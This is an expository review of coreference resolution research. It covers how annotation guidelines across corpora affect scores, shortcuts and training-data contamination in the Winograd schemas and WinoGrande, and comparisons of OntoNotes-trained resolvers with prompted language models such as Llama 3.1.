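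PreCo has about 36,000 training documents and LitBank has 80, so the researchers used only 1,000 documents each from PreCo and OntoNotes in every round of training. PreCo and LitBank also mark things mentioned only once, while OntoNotes doesn't. To reduce this difference, the researchers trained a mention detector on OntoNotes and added the 30,000 highest-scoring mentions that OntoNotes had not marked as *pseudo-singletons*, or clusters with one member.

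| Training data | OntoNotes | Average of three held-out corpora | GAP | Winograd questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 79.6 | 51.7 | 89.8 | 59.4 |
| PreCo | 58.8 | 45.6 | 87.3 | 62.7 |
| LitBank | 56.6 | 50.4 | 85.3 | 32.8 |
| All three, with pseudo-singletons | 79.6 | 55.5 | 88.7 | 59.4 |

Toshniwal and colleagues reported that the average over all eight datasets rose by 9.5 points. Most of that gain came from LitBank and PreCo, which had been added to the training data. On the three held-out corpora, the gain over training on OntoNotes alone was 3.8 points, and Toshniwal later called the out-of-domain improvement "moderate" in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*.

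Training on more corpora did not improve results on the two pronoun tests. The resolver was already right on nearly nine tenths of GAP. On the Winograd questions it stayed near 60%, where guessing gives 50%, and with only 271 questions the differences between 59% and 63% are noise. The contrast between the two tests fits the view that the encoder had become good at using whatever cues were left, such as grammatical position in GAP. Some of the failures may also have come from pronouns left unlinked, as on KnowRef. Unlinked pronouns probably explain why the LitBank model fell to 32.8% on the Winograd questions, since LitBank marks only people, places, organisations, buildings and vehicles, and many of the questions are about other things.

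One quiz question quoted several Emily Dickinson poems whose titles contain "I", and the resolver wrongly put every "I" and "my" into a single cluster. The surface cue failed here because, although a repeated "I" usually refers to the same speaker, the narrators of different poems need not be the same person.

### When corpora define coreference differently

A model may score low on another corpus only because that corpus's annotators followed different rules. Porada, Olteanu and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* and test it on seven English corpora. They distinguish what a researcher wants to measure, here the ability to resolve coreference in new text, from the procedure used to measure it. If two corpora define coreference differently, a drop in score from one to the other reflects both the model's ability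 and the difference in definitions.

The three largest corpora disagree on several points:

| Case | OntoNotes | PreCo | Phrase Detectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| General nouns, as in "dogs can bark" | Linked mainly to a pronoun or definite phrase | Linked freely | Linked freely |
| Verbs that name an event | Linked | Not linked | Not linked |
| "He" and "the teacher" in "he is the teacher" | Not linked | Linked | Not linked |
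| Modifiers, as in "Taiwan authorities" | Linked only if they are proper names | Linked freely | No stated limit |

In one PreCo text, melting permafrost can destroy "trees and forests", and later "trees fall into" holes. A resolver trained on OntoNotes did not link the two mentions of trees. This is an error under PreCo's annotation rules, but it is consistent with those of OntoNotes.

Porada and colleagues trained the LingMess resolver on each of the three corpora and scored it separately on the types of mention in dispute. They used a version of B-cubed that averages only over mentions of one type. These are the F1 scores on PreCo's test documents:

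| Type of mention | Share of PreCo mentions | Trained on OntoNotes | Trained on PreCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 64.2 | 76.3 |
| General nouns | 14% | 12.0 | 70.5 |
| Modifiers | 8% | 5.0 | 77.1 |
| Mentions that overlap another mention of the same thing | 7% | 11.6 | 55.9 |
| Mentions joined by "is" | 5% | 0.8 | 63.7 |

The disputed types together make up about a third of PreCo's mentions, so losses this large on them are enough to account for the whole 12-point gap between the two resolvers.

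Things mentioned only once have an even bigger effect on scores. Toshniwal and colleagues' OntoNotes-trained model scored only about 44 on PreCo, while LingMess, with the same encoder and training corpus, scored 64.5 in Porada and colleagues' evaluation. Judging by their count of mentions in PreCo's test set, Porada and colleagues appear to have left out things mentioned only once, which make up about half of all mentions. A resolver trained on OntoNotes never learns to mark these, so leaving them out probably explains most of the 20-point difference between the two studies.

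Differences in what corpora annotate can change which resolver scores higher. LinkAppend beat the OntoNotes-trained LingMess on four of five corpora, but on LitBank it scored 64.3 to LingMess's 65.5. Porada and colleagues suggest that this is because LingMess generally marks fewer mentions, which suits a corpus that annotates only a few types of entity.

Uneven quality in training data is a further complication. Phrase Detectives takes its training labels from players of an online game and its test labels from experts. LingMess scored 44.3 on the Phrase Detectives test set when trained on the players' labels, and 70.8 when trained on OntoNotes.

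More recent work points the same way. In *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics*, Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026) automatically assigned each cluster one of 29 types, such as person, event or plant, and scored the DeBERTa-based resolver Maverick on each type. They scored finding mentions and linking them separately. On LitBank, the version trained on OntoNotes was much worse at finding the mentions that LitBank marks, with an average F1 of 0.48 against 0.78 for the version trained on LitBank. When given the true mentions, both scored 0.53 on linking. On PreCo, the OntoNotes version still linked mentions less well, at 0.57 against 0.82. These averages are rough because they weight all types equally, including those with only a handful of mentions.

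They then added three invented stories of about 2,000 words each to LitBank's training data. When the stories were annotated under LitBank's narrow rules, the average score on OntoNotes and PreCo fell slightly, from 48.6 to 48.3. Annotating the same stories without limits on entity type raised it to 51.1. The text was identical, so the difference between 48.3 and 51.1 came from the annotation rules alone.

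### What remains when the definitions agree

OntoGUM follows the OntoNotes guidelines, so it is the best place to look for a drop that definitions can't explain:

| Resolver | OntoNotes | OntoGUM | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules | 57.8 | 39.7 | 18.1 |
| SpanBERT-large | 79.6 | 64.6 | 15.0 |
| LingMess | 80.9 | 66.7 | 14.2 |
| LinkAppend | 83.3 | 70.7 | 12.6 |

(The last two figures on OntoGUM come from Porada and colleagues, who used a later version of the corpus.)

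Datasets that share guidelines can still be annotated differently. LinkAppend linked "its" to the phrase containing it in "a Bart station all its own", which is an error under OntoGUM's annotation because the conversion program removes such links. But the disputed types that Porada and colleagues scored make up fewer than one in ten of OntoGUM's mentions, so they can't explain a drop of 13 points or more.

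LinkAppend's precision fell only from 82.9 to 78.3, while its recall fell from 83.7 to 64.6. A rule such as "take the nearest woman" would give wrong answers in new text, which would lower precision. The larger drop in recall is more typical of a resolver that leaves unfamiliar names and phrases unlinked. Either reliance on memorised words or a cautious mention detector would produce this pattern.

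The objection about definitions is weaker for pronouns. Corpora differ in how they treat general nouns, modifiers and "is", but they rarely disagree about whether "she" in a story is Emma or Anna. GAP and the Winograd questions also supply the candidates, so their scores depend much less on what a corpus counts as a mention. Differing guidelines therefore can't explain the failures on KnowRef and the Winograd questions, though these may be partly due to OntoNotes-trained resolvers leaving pronouns unlinked.

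### Larger encoders or better designs

Between 2019 and 2023, resolvers changed in both design and encoder. LinkAppend, for example, uses a *decoder*, a language model that writes out the links as text, instead of scoring pairs of spans. New designs usually came with a newer or larger language model, so the published scores don't show which of the two was responsible for any improvement.

Porada, Zou and Cheung (2024), in *A Controlled Reevaluation of Coreference Resolution Models*, compared five resolvers while holding the language model and other choices constant. Most of the improvement reported over five years disappeared. With language models of similar size, encoder-based designs were more accurate and faster than the newer decoder-based ones. LinkAppend's lead over LingMess on OntoNotes is thus probably due mainly to its 13 billion parameters.

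Lu and Ng compared four versions of the span model that all rank candidates in the same way. The versions scored 68.1 with static vectors, 73.0 with ELMo, 77.4 with SpanBERT-base and 79.6 with SpanBERT-large. Most of the progress after 2017 came from encoders that had learned from other text, which fits Durrett and Klein's suspicion in 2013 that OntoNotes contains too little information about meaning.

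Among the five encoder-based resolvers, newer ones were not always more accurate, and the oldest design transferred best to genres outside the training data. Researchers had judged new designs mainly by their OntoNotes scores for five years, and Porada, Zou and Cheung found no sign that this had made the designs better on other kinds of text.

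## Shortcuts in the pronoun tests themselves, 2018–2025

Levesque and colleagues intended the Winograd schemas to be a test that no program could pass using surface cues. From 2018, as language models' scores rose and then passed 90%, researchers searched the sentences for cues that the designers had missed. They found that word association reveals the answer in about one sentence in seven, and that many of the schemas occur in the text that language models learn from. These cues explain only part of the scores. Models took longer to do well on WinoGrande, a much larger test that researchers built to resist such cues, but by 2025 the best language model matched the human score on it too.

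### Word association and swapped names

Trichelair and colleagues measured the problem while models' scores were still low. They showed three people only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidates, and asked whether one candidate was much more strongly associated with the clause. If the candidates are a tree and the roof it fell on, "Now, I have to get it repaired" reveals the answer, since people repair roofs. "Next time, we should make more of them" fits two kinds of cookie equally well. All three people saw a strong association in 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.5%.

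Language models did much better on those 37 than on the others. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate and chose the version to which they assigned the higher probability. The 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 got 91.9% of the associative sentences right and 65.7% of the others. Leaving out the associative sentences lowers its overall score by only 3.5 points, from 69.2% to 65.7%, because there are so few of them.

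Swapping the candidates lowered accuracy more. In 131 of the sentences, the candidates can be swapped and the sentence still makes sense. GPT-2's accuracy on these fell from 67.9% to 61.8% after the swap. The accuracy of an ensemble of 14 older language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to guessing.

The test's small size was another weakness. With 273 sentences, a program that guesses has about a 4% chance of scoring above 55%. If ten such programs take the test, the chance that at least one scores above 55% is 37%. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's designers, reply that even 100 sentences are plenty to distinguish a system scoring 50% from people scoring 95%. The small size therefore casts doubt on scores in the fifties, but not on a score of 90%.

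### Fine-tuning BERT on easier sentences

A jump came in 2019 from the sentences that Rahman and Ng's students had written. Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues (2019), in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*, fine-tuned BERT on the 1,322 training sentences, after removing six that also appear among the schemas. They replaced each pronoun with a blank and trained BERT to fill it with the right candidate. The error to reduce was

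error = −log P(right) + α × max(0, log P(wrong) − log P(right) + β)

The first term falls as the right candidate becomes more probable. The second is zero when the right candidate is enough times as probable as the wrong one, for example at least 1.22 times with a margin β of 0.2.

Fine-tuning on Rahman and Ng's set raised BERT's accuracy on the schemas from 61.9% to 71.4%. The researchers also made 2.4 million training sentences from Wikipedia by blanking out the second occurrence of a repeated noun. Fine-tuning on these alone left accuracy at 61.9%. Fine-tuning on both sets raised it to 72.5%, or three more sentences correct than with Rahman and Ng's set alone.

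These results combine with those of Trichelair and colleagues, because both groups used the same 131 swappable sentences. As with KnowRef, a system's accuracy (here the average over both versions) and its consistency give the share of sentences it got right both times:

| System | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, swapped | Consistency | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
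| Ensemble of 14 language models | 63.4% | 53.4% | 44.3% | 31% |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 67.9% | 61.8% | 63.4% | 47% |
| BERT | 59.5% | 57.3% | 45.8% | 31% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 69.5% | 70.2% | 55.0% | 47% |
| BERT, fine-tuned, with Wikipedia practice | 73.2% | 71.0% | 55.0% | 50% |

Fine-tuning clearly helped, but even the best of these systems was reliable on only half of the sentences.

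About 1,300 sentences can hardly teach a model the facts needed for schemas on other topics. BERT more likely acquired much of the relevant knowledge in pretraining and learned from the sentences how to apply it. Consistent with this, RoBERTa, which differs from BERT mainly in having had more and better pretraining, later reached 83.1% after fine-tuning on the same set.

### WinoGrande and the AfLite filter

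In *WinoGrande*, a group at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tried to remove shortcuts on a large scale. Crowd workers wrote pairs of sentences that shared at least 70% of their words but had different answers. To keep workers from repeating themselves, the group also had them use a word from a random wikiHow article. The sentences have a blank instead of a pronoun. In one pair, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, so _ has less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, but changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel.

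The workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most checkers chose the intended answer, if they found it unambiguous, and if the words near the blank did not reveal the answer. About 53,000 questions, or 68%, passed.

People can't spot every pattern that runs through 53,000 questions, so the group also wrote a filtering program, AfLite. It works as follows:

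1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a vector.
3. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 vectors, and have each one answer the questions it did not train on.
4. Score each question by the share of those classifiers that got it right.
5. Delete the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
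6. Repeat until fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion or fewer than 10,000 are left.

In the first round, about 50 classifiers answer each question. If 40 of 50 are right, the question's score is 0.80 and the program may delete it.

In one pair of sentences that AfLite flagged, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak (in the other sentence, very strong). A program can solve both by matching the negative word with the person who did worse and the positive word with the person who did better. Pairing sentences so that one changed word flips the answer therefore does not by itself rule out shortcuts.

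After filtering, 12,282 questions remained. People got 94.0% of the test questions right by majority vote. RoBERTa got 79.1% after training on about 41,000 questions, including those that AfLite had removed. It got 67.6% with 2,558 training questions and scored at chance with 160. It also scored at chance when it saw only the words around the blank.

If RoBERTa's vector captured what a question meant, it would probably make the answer easy to read off, and AfLite would delete the question just as it deletes those with shortcuts. Some of the gap between RoBERTa and people follows from that. RoBERTa stayed at chance when trained only on the 9,248 filtered training questions, but reached 74.7% when trained on about 10,000 from the unfiltered set. It evidently needed the questions that AfLite had removed. Either those questions contain something useful for answering the harder ones, or some of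 their patterns survived the filter.

Training on WinoGrande raised RoBERTa's score on the original Winograd schemas to 90.1%. The WinoGrande paper warned that this gain might reflect flaws shared by the two tests as much as progress.

Kocijan and colleagues later found many flawed questions in the filtered set. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and word association is enough to answer who had terrible nerves. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one of the two "were square", and the sentence already says which. AfLite also deleted questions one at a time, and Kocijan and colleagues counted 56% of those left as having lost their partner sentence.

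The lost partners matter because questions without one are easier. When Elazar and colleagues retrained the same RoBERTa model, it got 78.3% of the development questions right, but only 71.5% of those that still had a partner, which implies about 84% on those without one.

### Half a sentence

Elazar and colleagues also gave this RoBERTa sentences that no person could answer. In one version, they removed both candidates from the text, so that the trophy sentence became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In the other, they kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. Here a point for a pair requires both answers to be right, so guessing gives 25%:

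| Test and scoring | Full sentence | Candidates removed | Pronoun's part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas, single sentences | 89.7% | 60.7% | 64.9% |
| Winograd schemas, pairs | 79.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| The same without the associative sentences, pairs | 79.1% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| WinoGrande, single sentences | 71.5% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| WinoGrande, pairs | 58.5% | 31.1% | 22.3% |

The schemas clearly contain leftover cues. If the model solves some pairs from the damaged text and guesses at the others, a score of 33.9% means that it solves about one pair in eight, and 40.4% about one in five. With the full sentences it got almost four pairs in five right, so cues of this kind leave most of that score unexplained.

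Tests that remove part of the sentence also can't reveal every rule a model might use. In "Emma thanked Anna because she was grateful", nobody can tell who "she" is if the first clause or the names are removed. A model that had learned only that the person who thanks is usually the grateful one would have to guess on the shortened versions and would solve the full sentence. But a rule that works for any two names, in either order, is part of the knowledge the schema was meant to test.

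Elazar and colleagues then tested whether models had this knowledge before any training on pronoun questions. They replaced the pronoun with the right answer and left out the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the trophy is too ...", the model had to choose between "large" and "small". The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 57.6% of the Winograd schema pairs and 20.8% of the WinoGrande pairs right. RoBERTa-large got 47.8% and 12.5%.

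A score below 25% probably means that a model often preferred the same word in both sentences of a pair, which earns no points.

The researchers concluded that the models had no real command of common sense and that most of the progress came from the large training sets. For instance, one of WinoGrande's training questions asks whether a steel property or a wooden one is harder. A model could learn from it the fact it needs for a Winograd schema about a steel ball crashing through a table.

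This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. ALBERT's 57.6% is more than twice the chance level, and the model still scored 54.8% when the associative sentences were left out. Elazar and colleagues put more weight on WinoGrande because its sentences contain fewer cues, but they acknowledge that its wording is less natural, which might confuse a model that hasn't been trained on it. ALBERT also improved suddenly with its first 500 training examples, far too few to teach it the facts involved. Elazar and colleagues accept that it may already have had some of the knowledge and learned how to reason with it.

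### Test sentences in the training text

A model might also do well on the original schemas because they were in its training data. The trophy example alone has appeared in hundreds of articles. RoBERTa solved that pair from both damaged versions, and Elazar and colleagues suspected that it had memorized the sentences.

*WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a search of two large public collections of training text, which found about 30% of the Winograd schema sentences in The Pile and 58.2% in RedPajama. A copy of a sentence may not include the answer, so these figures indicate how many sentences a model may have seen, not how many it solved from memory.

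Emami, Trischler and colleagues, whose 2020 study found most KnowRef sentences in Wikipedia, also reported that accuracy dropped significantly on test sentences that overlapped little with the usual training text. They then built KnowRef-60K, a larger set of web sentences with less of this overlap.

WinoGrande questions appear less often in training data. Gevers and colleagues searched for its development questions and found none in The Pile and 22, or 1.7%, in RedPajama. All 22 came from academic papers that quoted them as examples. Models trained on RedPajama did not do significantly better on those 22 than on the others, although a comparison with so few questions could miss a moderate effect.

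### The case that the test was defeated

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan and colleagues argue that language models solved the schemas without the common sense the test was meant to measure. The designers had assumed that a computer would have to resolve these pronouns as people seem to, by knowing facts about the world and reasoning from them. But a system can get the same answers in other ways. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, predicted in a 2011 email to Davis that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow kind of sentence.

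According to the same paper, the schemas also cover only a little of what people know. Only one involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs. Every schema names what its pronoun refers to, but people also easily understand "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", which never mentions the staff. Models that chose the right candidate often failed to pick the correct explanation for their choice. This finding covers models up to 2022, so it is weak evidence about later ones.

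The same paper grants that language models resolve pronouns very well, and that they would possibly, perhaps even probably, solve schemas on topics that the collection leaves out. It also points out that Elazar and colleagues' criticism applies to models trained on pronoun questions. GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the schemas without that training, although its training text included some of them.

The two sides disagree less about pronoun resolution itself than about what else the tests can show. A high score on the schemas is weak evidence of general common sense, which the schemas were designed to test. It is much better evidence that a system can resolve pronouns when gender, number and position don't settle the answer, because a rule based on position can't get both sentences of a pair right, and the word cues found so far account for a minority of the correct answers.

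### Rewording, translation and later scores

A model that understands a sentence should give the same answer when the sentence is reworded. Gevers and colleagues rewrote the WinoGrande development questions so that the blank comes at the end. Five language models proposed rewordings, and the researchers chose among them, corrected 433 by hand and left out 82 questions that were already faulty. All 18 models tested did worse on the new versions, by 6 to 12 points except for one small model that was already close to guessing. The strongest, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, fell from 78% to 70%.

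The scoring changed along with the wording. On the original questions, the researchers inserted each option and compared how probable the rest of the sentence was. The reworded questions end with the blank, so they compared how probable the options themselves were. A model could then choose a name because it is more common, and long options are at a disadvantage because each extra piece of a word lowers the total probability. Gevers and colleagues consider the new scoring the better measure and suggest that it could explain the drop. If so, the drop isn't clear evidence that the models had relied on the original wording.

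Rewording lowered accuracy more where exposure was greater. On samples of 100 questions, the same Llama model fell 22 points on the Winograd schemas, from 88% to 66%, and 9 points on WinoGrande's test set. The scoring also changed in both cases, so the difference between the two drops is better evidence that the model had memorised schemas than either drop alone.

*CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) also uses near-identical sentences, but to test whether a model understands what a sentence pattern implies. The test contains no ambiguous pronouns. After "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", for example, a model has to judge whether Emma or Lisa is harder to help. Oba and Sugawara swap the names to catch models that prefer one name or position. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine patterns correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters did poorly on some. A related GPT-5 model wrote the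 example sentences, which may have made them easier for GPT-5.

The best evidence against simple memorisation on WinoGrande comes from a translation. Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, had specialists translate all 1,767 test questions by hand, and gave each model three worked examples before asking the questions:

| Model | English | Estonian, human translation |
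|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 83.5% | 82.9% |

The models could not have seen the Estonian sentences before, yet their average fell by only 0.4 points. The translators also repaired 89 questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked, which probably raised the Estonian scores by a point or two. Even so, the loss is small for a language with far less training text than English. However, the translation keeps the structure of each question, so models could still use patterns that don't depend on English words.

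The 89 faulty questions make up 5% of the test, so a reader who understood all the others and guessed on these would score about 97.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored within three points of that, slightly above the 94.0% that people scored in 2019. More capable models have come out since, and there is little room left on WinoGrande to measure differences between them.

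## OntoNotes-trained resolvers against prompted language models, 2023–2026

By 2025 the best language models answered WinoGrande questions about as well as people do. But a language model can do well on pronouns that need knowledge and still do worse on ordinary text than a small resolver trained on OntoNotes. In 2024, Porada and Cheung found that Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, beat a strong resolver on the Winograd schemas but did worse on pronouns from news, Wikipedia and English exams.

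### The challenge-set assumption

A challenge set is a collection of deliberately difficult cases of some wider task. The Winograd schemas are a challenge set for pronouns. Researchers have often reported a language model's score on the schemas without any score on ordinary text, which makes sense only if the first is a guide to the second. Porada and Cheung call this the *challenge-set assumption* and define it as a claim about rankings. If U(A, C) is the score of system A on the challenge set C, and D is another dataset for the same task, then for any two systems A and B

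if U(A, C) > U(B, C), then U(A, D) > U(B, D)

The idea is that a system that beats another on the hard cases will also beat it on the easy ones. One pair of systems that swap places between the two datasets would refute this as a general rule, whatever their scores.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the designers of the Winograd schemas, describe the schemas as a test for programs already claimed to have solved pronoun resolution. The designers did not intend them for programs that had never been shown to resolve ordinary pronouns.

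### Eleven datasets, one kind of question

Porada and Cheung converted eleven datasets to a single format, in which each item has a passage, a pronoun and two candidates, exactly one of them correct. Five of the datasets contain constructed or altered sentences. These are two versions of the Winograd schemas, DPR, KnowRef-60K, and the WinoGrande questions about people, with a pronoun in place of the blank. The other six, which contain pronouns from real text, are OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo, GAP, a corpus of news and conversation called ARRAU, and PDP, a set of 80 pronouns collected for the Winograd contest.

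To convert the full coreference corpora, the researchers took 16 pronouns, such as "she", "it", "their" and "those". They kept an occurrence of a pronoun if its sentence and the two before it together contained exactly one noun phrase that the pronoun refers to and at least one annotated mention of something else. If there were several other mentions, they picked one at random.

Choosing the wrong candidate at random makes many of these questions easy and doesn't guarantee that any are hard. In "Reporters asked the president about the budget, and she promised that it would pass," the correct candidate for "she" is "the president". The wrong candidate has to be "the budget", because "Reporters" is mentioned only once and OntoNotes doesn't mark such mentions. The question is easy because "she" can't refer to something inanimate.

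The resolver was the OntoNotes-trained version of Maverick, which Gatti and colleagues describe as an encoder-only model that learns to find mentions and cluster them. According to *End-to-End Dialog Neural Coreference Resolution* (2025), it has about 500 million parameters and outperforms resolvers with up to 13 billion. Llama 3.1 70B has about 140 times as many parameters as Maverick.

Llama was a *prompted language model*, meaning that it received its instructions in words and had no training on a coreference corpus. Each prompt contained 32 worked examples, then the passage with the pronoun and the candidates marked, then a question asking what the pronoun refers to. The researchers compared the probabilities that Llama assigned to the two candidates and took the more probable candidate as its answer. Both systems had to link each pronoun to one of the two candidates, so random guessing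 would score 50%.

The assumption held in a first comparison between smaller language models and the Stanford rules. Llama 3.1 8B, without worked examples, generally beat the rules on both kinds of dataset, as did models from the OLMo and Mistral families.

### The reversal

Against Maverick, the assumption broke down. The table gives the share of correct answers, along with those of a combined system that the researchers built afterwards. It omits PDP, which they considered too small for this comparison:

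| Dataset | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| OntoGUM | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| PreCo | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ARRAU | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GAP | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| KnowRef-60K | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DPR | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Winograd schemas, SuperGLUE version | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Winograd schemas, 273 sentences | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
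| WinoGrande, people only | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Maverick did better on the first six datasets and Llama on the last four. On PreCo, Maverick made half as many errors as Llama. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama on the training questions of DPR and WinoGrande made the contrast between constructed and attested pronouns even stronger, and evidently did little to improve its results on ordinary sentences.

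Maverick's lead on OntoNotes is the least informative of its leads, since the test documents share so many words with its training documents. Porada and Cheung checked this by running the version of Maverick trained on PreCo. Its accuracy on OntoNotes pronouns was 0.71, against 0.87 for Llama, so a trained resolver doesn't automatically beat a language model on ordinary text. Stronger evidence for Maverick is that the OntoNotes version also led on OntoGUM, PreCo, ARRAU and GAP, none of which it had trained on. Differences in annotation guidelines matter little in these comparisons, since each question supplies the candidates.

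KnowRef-60K is the exception. Its pronouns agree with both candidates and need knowledge to resolve, like those in the schemas, but Maverick beat Llama on it by 14 points. Porada and Cheung suggest that this is because its sentences came from ordinary web text with only the names changed. If so, which system does better may depend less on how difficult the pronoun is than on whether someone wrote the sentence as a test.

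Porada's 2025 thesis, which includes these experiments, describes the problem in terms from measurement theory. Two tests of the same ability should rank systems in the same order, and when they don't, at least one also measures something else.

### Does an OntoNotes resolver still collapse?

In 2019, five resolvers trained or tuned on OntoNotes scored between 49% and 60% on KnowRef. Maverick scored well above that on the Winograd schemas, at 71%, give or take roughly five points. It got about 194 of 273 sentences right, while guessing would get about 137. Word association can't account for the score either, because Trichelair and colleagues found strong associations in 13.5% of the schemas. A system that solved all of those and guessed at the rest would score about 57%.

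The claim that resolvers trained on OntoNotes fail on pronouns that need knowledge holds for the resolvers of 2011 to 2018, but it is no longer true in general. Although Maverick was also trained on OntoNotes, it started from a pretrained encoder, and the OntoNotes training evidently did not erase the knowledge gained in pretraining.

Some of the improvement, however, comes from the format of the question. In 2021, the resolver that Toshniwal and colleagues built on Longformer scored 59% on almost the same Winograd questions, but it could leave a pronoun unlinked. Forcing it to choose between two names would have raised that score by an unknown amount.

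Another reason for caution is that Maverick got only 60% of the pronouns in WinoGrande right, so the old description is still nearly right on that test. WinoGrande's less natural wording may partly explain the low score, since the KnowRef-60K result suggests that Maverick does better on sentences that began as ordinary text.

Forced-choice tests can also overstate a language model's ability. *CORRECT-DETECT* (Shore, Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o short sentences with two people and one pronoun, and let them answer on a five-step scale from "definitely" one person through "mostly ambiguous" to "definitely" the other. In some sentences the wording favors one reading, as in "Matthew emailed Joshua because he wanted to ask a question." When "probably" counted as well as "definitely", human participants chose the favored person 77% of the time, GPT-4o 80% and Llama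 only 43%. Llama chose "mostly ambiguous" far more often than the human participants did.

Both models also barely changed their answers when the sentences were ambiguous, whereas people shifted clearly towards "ambiguous". With other prompts the models could do well at resolving pronouns or at spotting ambiguity, but Shore and colleagues found no prompt that worked for both. Llama's 82% on the schemas therefore applies to cases where someone has already established that there is an answer and narrowed it down to two candidates.

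### Why the language model lost on ordinary text

Schemas never require agreement in gender or number, so a language model might do well on them while neglecting these cues elsewhere. Porada and Cheung tested this on ARRAU, where human annotators have recorded such properties. They added statements to the prompt, for example that the grammatical gender of "Jim" is male:

| Added to the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B on ARRAU |
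|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.87 |
| Number | 0.85 |
| Type (person, organization or place) | 0.86 |
| Distance between the mentions | 0.84 |
| The right answer | 0.99 |

The last row is a control showing that Llama could use a helpful statement when given one. The statements about gender, number, type and distance changed almost nothing, so Llama either already used these cues or made its errors for other reasons.

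A second explanation is that schemas suit the way language models learn. Language models are trained to estimate how likely a text is, and the trophy sentence is more likely with "the trophy" in place of "it" than with "the suitcase". Substitution doesn't always work for ordinary pronouns. In "Robert woke up before he went to school", "he" refers to Robert, but "Robert woke up before Robert went to school" is a strange sentence that seems to involve two Roberts. Porada and Cheung offer this explanation only as a hypothesis. Their experiment doesn't test it, because their prompts asked about the pronoun directly instead of substituting names.

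The third explanation is that a trained resolver is good at tracking people and things mentioned often in a text, while the language model is better with those mentioned rarely. Porada and Cheung built this idea into the combined system. Maverick first clusters the whole document. If the pronoun's cluster has more than two mentions, the system uses Maverick's answer, and otherwise Llama's. In "Emma thanked Anna because she had helped", the cluster would contain "she" and one name, so Llama would decide. In the passage about the French president, "she" belongs with "The new president of France" and "the president", so Maverick would decide.

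The combined system was at least as accurate as either of its parts on every dataset in the table except OntoNotes and KnowRef-60K. Most of the gains are small. The two-point gain on the 273 schemas amounts to about five sentences and could be chance, as could the one-point gain on PreCo.

The rule may also succeed partly by detecting which kind of test a pronoun came from and passing it to the system that does better on that kind. Schemas are one or two sentences long, so their clusters rarely have three mentions, while clusters in news reports often do. Such sorting would explain the poor result on KnowRef-60K, which puzzled the researchers, because its short items would mostly go to Llama, the weaker system there.

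GAP is better evidence for the explanation because all its passages come from Wikipedia. Llama was 11 points behind Maverick on GAP as a whole, but giving Llama the pronouns with small clusters and Maverick the rest raised accuracy from 0.88 to 0.91, a significant gain by the paper's fairly loose standard (p < 0.1). Llama must therefore have been better than Maverick on the pronouns it received.

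### Full coreference in many languages

Choosing between two candidates is only a small part of coreference resolution. In the yearly Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution, systems also have to find the mentions and cluster them, and in languages such as Spanish they have to mark where a speaker leaves a pronoun out. The competition compares language models with resolvers trained on its own collection of corpora, which does not include OntoNotes. Systems are ranked by a CoNLL score that requires only the head word of a mention to match, averaged over all datasets.

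Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report on the first edition with a separate track for language models. Novák, Konopík and colleagues (2026), in *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution*, report on the next:

| System | 2025 (22 datasets) | 2026 (27 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained resolver (CorPipe) | 75.84 | 77.11 |
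| Best fine-tuned language model | 62.96 (Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters) | 74.32 (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) |
| Best prompted language model | 61.74 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 46.19 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Organizers' baseline | 56.01 | 54.54 |

The best language model was almost 13 points behind the best other system in 2025 and less than 3 points behind in 2026. On two of the English corpora, they were nearly level in 2026. The language model scored 76.9 on GUM, against 77.4 for the other system, and 85.4 on LitBank, against 85.3.

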